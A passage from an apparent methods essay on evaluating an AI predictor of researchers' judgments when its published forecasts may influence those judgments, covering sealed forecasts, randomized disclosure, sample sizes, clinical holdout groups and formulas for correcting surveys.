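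| Week | What happens | Who can read the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Write the pool and test the wording on outsiders; invite about 91 experts and screen those who accept | Nobody, as the predictor hasn't run |
| 4 | Run both versions of the predictor and its rivals on all 200 questions; seal each group separately, along with the scoring and exclusion rules | The custodian, and the few team members with access to one version per question |
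| 5 | Draw the 20 groups and split the experts by public lottery | No change |
| 6–9 | The main panel answers alone, then locks | No change |
| 10 | Panelists discuss 15 questions and lock revised answers, then try to pick out the team's forecasts | Panelists see both numbers for ten questions each, after the final lock |
| 11 | Clean the data, then open and score 75 forecasts; publish them with the 100 that the lottery passed over | Everyone, except for the reserve's 25 questions |
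| 30 | Seal a new version's forecasts for the reserve's 25 questions | The custodian |
| 31–33 | The reserve panel answers and locks; open and score | Everyone |

Sealing each group separately lets the developers open some groups and leave others closed. Each group's file still needs its own random string, because five whole-number percentages have only about ten billion possible combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

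At twelve minutes per question, each expert works for five hours and the whole panel for 300. The panelists discuss the ten questions with the widest spread of answers, plus five chosen at random to test whether discussion also changes answers on ordinary questions. Four panelists discuss each question for twenty minutes, which adds 20 hours of work. Users wait about seven weeks for most of the forecasts.

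With 16 answers per question, the standard error of 5 points makes every predictor look slightly worse than it is. A predictor whose typical error against the field's true average is 15 points would appear to be off by 15.8. The evaluator can estimate the noise from the spread of answers and subtract it. If a quarter of the main panel drops out, each question still gets 12 answers on average, and the apparent error rises only to 16.1. If someone leaks the forecasts for one group before the panel has answered, the reserve can take over that group's five questions with an extra hour of work each, as long as the reserve hasn't seen the leaked forecasts.

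The reserve lets the developers compare the new version with the old on questions where neither version's forecasts have been public. Both versions forecast answers to the same 25 questions, which makes the comparison more precise than if each had a different set. If the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the average difference has a standard error of 2. An improvement of less than about 4 points could then easily be luck.

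The new version will also have had another half year of papers to learn from, and so will the reserve panel. If the new version's forecasts are more accurate than the old version's, it may just have more information about recent opinion. To separate this from better forecasting, the developers could give the old version the new papers in week 30, run it again, and seal those forecasts too.

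## Measuring the shift when forecasts are already public

An evaluator may start work after the developers have posted their forecasts and researchers have read them. No panel can then answer those questions fully blind, but the evaluator can still measure how far researchers move toward this predictor's forecasts and use that to estimate what the blind answers would have been. This works best if the evaluator can randomly assign which forecast each researcher sees.

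### Showing forecasts at random

Suppose the forty researchers from the debate example each answer twenty new questions, and a computer picks ten of the twenty at random for each researcher. On those ten she sees the predictor's forecast before answering, and on the other ten she doesn't. Each question then gets about twenty answers from people who saw its forecast and twenty from people who didn't. Apart from the forecast, the two groups differ only by chance, so the evaluator can estimate the weight on the forecast as

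w = (shown mean − unshown mean) / (forecast − unshown mean).

If the unshown group averages 40%, the shown group 48%, and the forecast is 60%, the weight is 8/20, or 0.4.

The questions should be new because the unshown group may already have read a published forecast. If half of them had, and had moved as far as people who see it on the screen, they would average 44%. The estimate would then be 4/16, or 0.25, which is too low. Measuring the weight on unpublished forecasts avoids this problem, but a forecast on the screen probably shifts researchers' answers more than one they read weeks ago. The evaluator can match the published case more closely by sending out the forecasts a few weeks before the questionnaire.

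The formula is unreliable when the forecast is close to what researchers already think. Had the forecast been 42%, a weight of 0.4 would have moved the shown group by only 0.8 points. If that group also answered 3 points higher by chance, the estimated weight would be 1.9. Averaging such estimates over many questions would let the least informative questions dominate. A better method is to plot each question's shift against its gap, which is the forecast minus the unshown group's mean, and fit a line through the origin. The slope estimates the weight, and questions with large gaps count most.

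Even the slope is biased if the evaluator calculates both the shift and the gap from the same unshown group's answers. When that group happens to be unusually pessimistic on a question, both look too large, which creates a false relation between them. With twenty unshown answers per question, a standard deviation of 25 points among those answers, and typical gaps of 10 points, the slope would be about 0.24 even if seeing the forecast had changed nobody's answer. With typical gaps of 20 points, it would be about 0.07.

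Randomly splitting the unshown answers into two halves fixes this. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the shift measured against one half by the gap measured against the other. They then add up these products across questions and divide by the sum of the products of the two halves' gaps.

### How many experts the test needs

The simplest design asks each expert one question and shows the forecast to half of them. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point shift, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the number of experts in each group is

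n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 8² ≈ 154,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. That makes 308 experts in total, more than twice as many as answered Berg and colleagues' alignment survey. Detecting a shift of 4 points would take four times as many.

Detecting a shift is also easier than measuring it. With 154 experts per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the forecast is 20 points from the blind average, an estimated weight of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.68. That interval is enough to conclude that the forecast had some effect, but it is too wide to show how much of the agreement the forecast caused.

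Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out sample sizes for yes-or-no outcomes. If *a* and *b* are the shares who say yes in the two groups, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

people for a chi-squared test at the 5% level. For shares of 40% and 48%, this gives about 296. A planner should treat that as a minimum, because at this size the expected result only just reaches significance, so roughly half of such studies would miss the effect. An 80% chance of detection takes about 600 per group.

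Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the number of cases available. Their example uses data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the full data for men, but tests on random samples of 100,000 cases detected the effect only 52% of the time, because it was tiny and clicks were very rare.

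If an evaluator asks forty researchers a single question and shows the forecast to twenty of them, the smallest shift that the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is about 22 points. Suppose the forecast is 20 points from the average answer of those who hadn't seen it. Every researcher who saw it could adopt it, and the difference between the groups might still not be significant. An evaluator who finds no effect should report the smallest shift that the test could reliably have detected.

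### What many questions per expert add

If forty researchers answer twenty questions each and see forecasts on half of them, the evaluator gets 800 answers, half of them made with forecasts. Some researchers will be more optimistic than others on every question, but a researcher's optimism affects her answers with and without forecasts equally, so it cancels when the evaluator compares the two. If such differences account for a fifth of the variance, the standard error of the average shift toward the forecasts is about 1.6 points, much smaller than in the study with 308 experts.

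That advantage disappears if twenty researchers see every forecast and the other twenty see none. Each researcher's twenty answers tend to lean the same way, and under this design that lean no longer cancels out. The 800 answers are only as informative as about 167 independent ones, so the standard error rises to 3.9 points.

When each researcher sees only some of the forecasts, those forecasts can still affect her answers to related questions whose forecasts she hasn't seen, as happens with held-back questions. This makes the estimated weight too low. The evaluator can avoid most of this by sorting the twenty questions into four groups of five related questions and showing each researcher all the forecasts in two of the groups.

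Correlation between answers offsets some of this gain in precision. If a researcher's answers within a group have a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for her general optimism, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points. It rises further, to about 2.6, if researchers differ in their weights as much as Bruun and colleagues' clinicians did, because forty people are a small sample of the possible reactions. The design is still slightly more precise than the one that needs 308 experts.

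### Altering the forecasts on purpose

Gower-Winter and Krempl's test randomizes the prediction itself, not just whether a forecast is shown. They explain why an evaluator can't just compare cases with high predictions to cases with low ones. A competent predictor gives high numbers to the proposals that researchers like, so their answers would differ between the two sets even if nobody had read a forecast.

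For the debate question, where the real forecast is 60%, the evaluator could tell half the researchers that it is 50% and the other half that it is 70%. With a blind average of 40% and a weight of 0.4, the groups would average 44% and 52%. The weight is the 8-point difference divided by the 20 points between the two displayed numbers. The evaluator chooses those numbers, so the divisor can't be close to zero, and the calculation doesn't require the blind average. Showing 40% and 80% instead would double the difference and cut the number of researchers needed per group from 154 to 39, although researchers might dismiss a forecast of 80%.

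A milder version adds a little random noise to every forecast. In a simulation in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022), even small amounts of noise were enough to separate a prediction's effect from the effect of the underlying facts. The simulation used 200,000 examples, far more than any panel will provide. If the noise is bounded, the result also applies only to forecasts near the ones that people saw.

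An altered forecast is a false statement about what the predictor said, so this design needs more safeguards than random disclosure does. An independent ethics committee should review it first. Researchers should consent in advance to a study in which some forecasts may not be genuine, and they should be free to leave. This warning will probably make them trust every forecast less, so the study may underestimate the weight they give to published forecasts.

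As soon as the answers are locked, the evaluator should tell each researcher which forecasts were altered and what the real ones were, and let her withdraw her answers. Even after this debriefing, a researcher may keep an argument she would never have looked for without the false number, like the grant reviewer who found a plausible flaw after seeing invented scores. The evaluator should therefore avoid questions on which someone is about to make a decision. Alignment research is also a small field, and researchers who feel tricked may refuse to join the next panel.

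An evaluator can often avoid deceiving researchers by running two versions of the predictor and randomly choosing which version's forecast each researcher sees. If one version gives 52% and the other 66%, both forecasts are genuine, and the evaluator can use the difference between them, instead of an altered forecast, to measure how forecasts shift judgments. The method has little power on questions where the versions agree, and the questions where they disagree may not be typical.

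### Answers from before and after publication

Often, forecasts were published without randomization, but there is a survey from before they came out. Suppose researchers' answers averaged 40% in that survey and 46% after publication. Something else, such as a new debate experiment, may have caused part of the rise. To allow for this, the evaluator can check how answers changed on similar questions whose forecasts stayed private. If those answers rose by 2 points, the evaluator attributes the other 4 to the published forecast.

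That calculation assumes that both sets of questions would have moved equally without publication. This is doubtful if the predictor is good, since it may have forecast 60% because opinion was already heading there. Ordinary learning would then look like the influence of the forecast. Two surveys from before publication would help the evaluator check whether answers were already moving toward the forecasts.

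If no answers were collected before publication, the evaluator has to estimate what they would have been. Boeken and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't in general determine what would have happened without publication from data collected after it, unless someone randomizes publication or adds further assumptions. Their solution relies on a "domain pivot", a set of variables, measured both with and without publication, that accounts for every way publication affects the outcome.

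In an invented example, the forecast influences researchers only by leading them to a particular paper on debate. An earlier survey found that 20% had read the paper, but didn't ask what they thought of debate. After the forecast is published, 60% have read it. Readers' judgments of debate now average 52% and non-readers' average 36%, so the overall average is 45.6%. Applying the same two averages to the old reading rates gives an estimated blind average of 39.2%. The estimate fails if the forecast number itself also swayed people, or if those who read the paper because of the forecast differ from those who had already read it.

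### Comparing people who saw the forecast with people who didn't

Comparing researchers who say they saw the forecast with those who say they didn't can give a badly wrong estimate of its weight, because the researchers chose which group they were in. Take the earlier case in which enthusiasts for AI tools average 50% and skeptics 30%, with a forecast of 60% and a true weight of 0.4. If only the enthusiasts see the forecast, they move to 54%, and comparing them with the skeptics gives a weight of 24/30, or 0.8. If only the skeptics see it, they move to 42%, and the same comparison gives −0.8.

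Earlier answers from the same people solve most of this problem. The enthusiasts moved 4 of a possible 10 points and the skeptics 12 of a possible 30, so both cases give 0.4, provided nothing else changed their minds.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of people in a sample who changed their behavior because of a prediction. In its example, a company counts how many drivers in a sample switched routes and uses that share to estimate how drivers across a whole region responded. An evaluator could similarly count the researchers who changed their answers after reading a forecast. The count would show how widespread the influence is, but not how much each person's answer changed. It would also include researchers who would have changed their answers without reading the forecast.

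### When a record of forecasts and answers is enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when observed data can identify the effect of a prediction, meaning that with unlimited data only one size of effect would fit. They consider an outcome Y that depends on the facts of a case, X, and on the prediction, Ŷ. The quantity they want is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome in a case with facts x if someone sets the prediction to ŷ. Here X would be the question and the evidence about it, and Y the researchers' answer.

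A prediction's effect on the outcome provably can't be identified in general if the predictor always gives the same prediction for the same facts. Each question then comes with only one forecast. If researchers answer 60% to a question with a forecast of 60%, they may have followed the forecast or reached the same conclusion from the evidence, and more questions of the same kind won't show which. In a simulation of this case, the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, including the part that the facts had caused. An evaluator who made this mistake with a good predictor would conclude that researchers adopt its forecasts completely.

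Random variation in the forecasts solves the problem, as in the designs above. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found two other solutions, but both work only if the combined effect of the facts and the prediction is the sum of their separate effects.

One way to measure the shift works when the predictor is more complicated than the relation between the evidence and researchers' answers. Suppose that, without the forecasts, the answers would rise in a straight line with the strength of the evidence, but the forecasts follow a curve. Any matching curve in the answers must then have come from the forecasts, and its size shows how strong their effect is. This method is risky with a predictor of expert judgment because the developers trained it to copy any curves in the experts' judgments, so a curve that appears in both may have started with the experts.

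The other solution uses predictions published as categories. Suppose the developers publish only "most will say yes" or "most will say no", depending on whether the predictor's private estimate is above 50%. Questions with private estimates of 49% and 51% should be nearly alike, except for the published label. If 48% of researchers say yes just below the cutoff and 54% just above it, the change in label probably added about 6 points. But with a few hundred questions, only a handful may lie close enough to the cutoff to compare. If the effects aren't additive, the result also applies only near the cutoff.

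All these methods work only if the developers recorded each forecast, and the cutoff method also needs the private estimates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues complain that datasets rarely include such records. A team that can't run an experiment now should at least keep these records so that someone can analyze them later.

The methods also assume that a forecast affects only the person who receives it. But researchers talk to one another, so someone who wasn't shown the forecast may hear the argument from a colleague who was. The difference between the groups will then understate publication's effect on the whole field. To include the effect of conversations, the evaluator can publish the forecasts for a random half of the questions to everyone and withhold the rest. If the published forecasts end up closer to researchers' answers than the withheld ones do, publication probably caused the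 difference.

### Holdout groups in clinical risk prediction

Doctors use the ASPRE score to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Women with high scores often get aspirin, which lowers the risk. Updating the score with data from these patients could make it underestimate the risk, as with the warning systems described earlier. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose choosing some patients at random to receive no score. Doctors treat these patients using the best practice available without a score, and the developers update the score using only these patients' data.

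Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using patients who received a score but no treatment as a substitute, since doctors decide not to treat partly because of the score. Someone evaluating a predictor might make a similar mistake by keeping only the researchers who say the forecast didn't change their minds. Many of these researchers will have agreed with the forecast from the start, so their average judgment would be too close to it.

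The size of the holdout group involves a trade-off, because its members lose the benefit of the score while everyone else gains from a more accurate one. With N patients and n of them held out, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score the developers fitted to n held-out cases. (This k₁ and k₂ have nothing to do with the k used below for correcting surveys.) As n grows, k₂ falls, but by less each time. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that under these conditions there is a best size somewhere between the extremes.

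Suppose there are 1,000 patients, k₁ is 1, and k₂(n) is 0.6 + 4/n. Holding out 100 patients gives the lowest total cost, 676, while holding out 25 or 400 gives 766. With 4,000 patients, the best number to hold out is 200, which is 5% of the patients instead of 10%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that the same holds over many updates. Under their assumptions, the total cost with a holdout group can grow more slowly than the population N, roughly as N to the power of two thirds. If developers never update the score, or update it using patients who received scores, the total cost grows at least in proportion to N.

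For a predictor of expert opinion, the held-out cases are questions whose forecasts stay unpublished. People who would have used those forecasts go without them, but holding them out gives a better estimate of how far to trust the published ones. This makes holdouts easier to justify than in medicine, where a patient without a score may be harmed. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that withholding scores looks ethically doubtful. They defend it by arguing that the alternative is often a worse score for everyone, but accept that in some settings leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable.

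Doctors can also learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients in the holdout group. If such changes last, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept them as part of normal practice, which the next score should reflect. An evaluator who wants researchers' blind judgment can't accept them, because they came from the predictor under test. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also suggest having some doctors see only patients with scores and others only patients without, which is more useful here. The doctors in the second group would be like a reserve panel that stays away from the forecasts.

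### Correcting a survey result

Once the evaluator has estimates of the exposure share and the weight, they can work backwards from the survey. Write *k* for their product *ew*, y′ for the average in the exposed survey, and *p* for the forecast. The survey average has moved a fraction *k* of the way from the blind average *y* to the forecast, so

y = (y′ − kp) / (1 − k).

In the debate example, the survey average was 44% and the forecast was 60%. Half the panel was exposed and the weight was 0.4, so *k* is 0.2. The formula gives (44 − 12)/0.8, or 40%, which is the blind average. The table shows how much the answer depends on *k*.

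| Assumed k | Estimated blind average | Estimated true error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 16 points |
| 0.1 | 42.2% | 17.8 points |
| 0.2 | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 37.1% | 22.9 points |
| 0.5 | 28% | 32 points |

If *k* could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the blind average was between about 42% and 37%. That may be precise enough to compare the two forecasts. The unpublished rival forecast of 25% would have been closer to the blind average than the published one for any *k* above about 0.09, so the evaluator would conclude that the rival was better for every *k* in this range.

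The correction also magnifies sampling noise. If judgments have a standard deviation of 25 points, half of the forty researchers have been exposed to the forecast, and the weight is 0.4, the survey average has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Dividing by 0.8 raises it to 4.1. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that estimating people's reaction from a sample adds further error. If the weight comes from the 308-expert study and the exposure share is uncertain by about 0.1, the total standard error is about 4.6 points.

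If the evaluator knows which twenty researchers never encountered the forecast, an estimate from their answers alone would have a standard error of 5.6 points. This is less precise but requires no estimate of the weight. It assumes instead that the twenty resemble the rest of the panel. Computing both estimates is a useful check, since a large difference between them suggests that one of the assumptions is wrong.

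Averaging over many questions removes most of the sampling noise, but it doesn't remove a mistake in the weight, because the same mistake affects every correction. Evaluators should therefore report a predictor's score across the whole plausible range of *k*, and choose that range before they see the score.

### When to drop a question

The formula cannot correct some survey results. If the survey average equals the forecast, the formula returns the forecast for any *k* below 1, so the forecast still gets a perfect score. In the earlier yes-or-no example, 70% of researchers said yes after a forecast of 70%, but only 40% would have said yes without it. The formula would still return 70% because it assumes that people move a fixed fraction of the distance to the forecast, whereas these researchers reacted to a threshold.

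An impossible answer is an easier warning to notice. With a forecast of 90%, a survey average of 30% and *k* of 0.4, the estimated blind average is −10%. Either the assumed *k* is too high, the formula doesn't describe how these people reacted, or sampling noise caused the result. Rounding the answer up to 0% would hide the problem.

Dropping the questions on which the corrected answer depends most on *k* would make the predictor look better than it is. The correction is most sensitive to *k* when the survey result is far from the forecast, so this would remove the predictor's worst misses.

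The evaluator should decide whether to drop a question based on exposure alone, before comparing any forecast with an answer. A reasonable rule would be to drop a question if *k* could plausibly exceed 0.4, or if nobody can estimate the exposed share of the panel to within about 0.2. At a *k* of 0.4, the correction multiplies errors in the survey average by 1.7. These cutoffs are judgment calls, and a close comparison between two predictors would need stricter ones. Widely discussed questions will be dropped most often, so the evaluator should list the dropped questions in the report and note that the score may not apply to similar ones.

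### Teaching the predictor about its own influence

Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small cases in which a prediction can affect its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data so that the predictor can learn the effects of releasing a given forecast. Disclosing forecasts at random would produce suitable cases, because each answer comes with a record of what the researcher saw, and chance decided whether she saw it.

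A predictor that learned well from such cases could estimate how a panel would react to a new forecast, and perhaps supply the weight for the correction. The small cases would need to resemble the real ones, because researchers may follow a forecast about a trivial question more readily than one about a method they have spent years defending. The evaluator also shouldn't let a predictor supply the weight for correcting its own test, since an error in that weight could raise the predictor's score. That weight should come from answers the predictor hasn't trained on.
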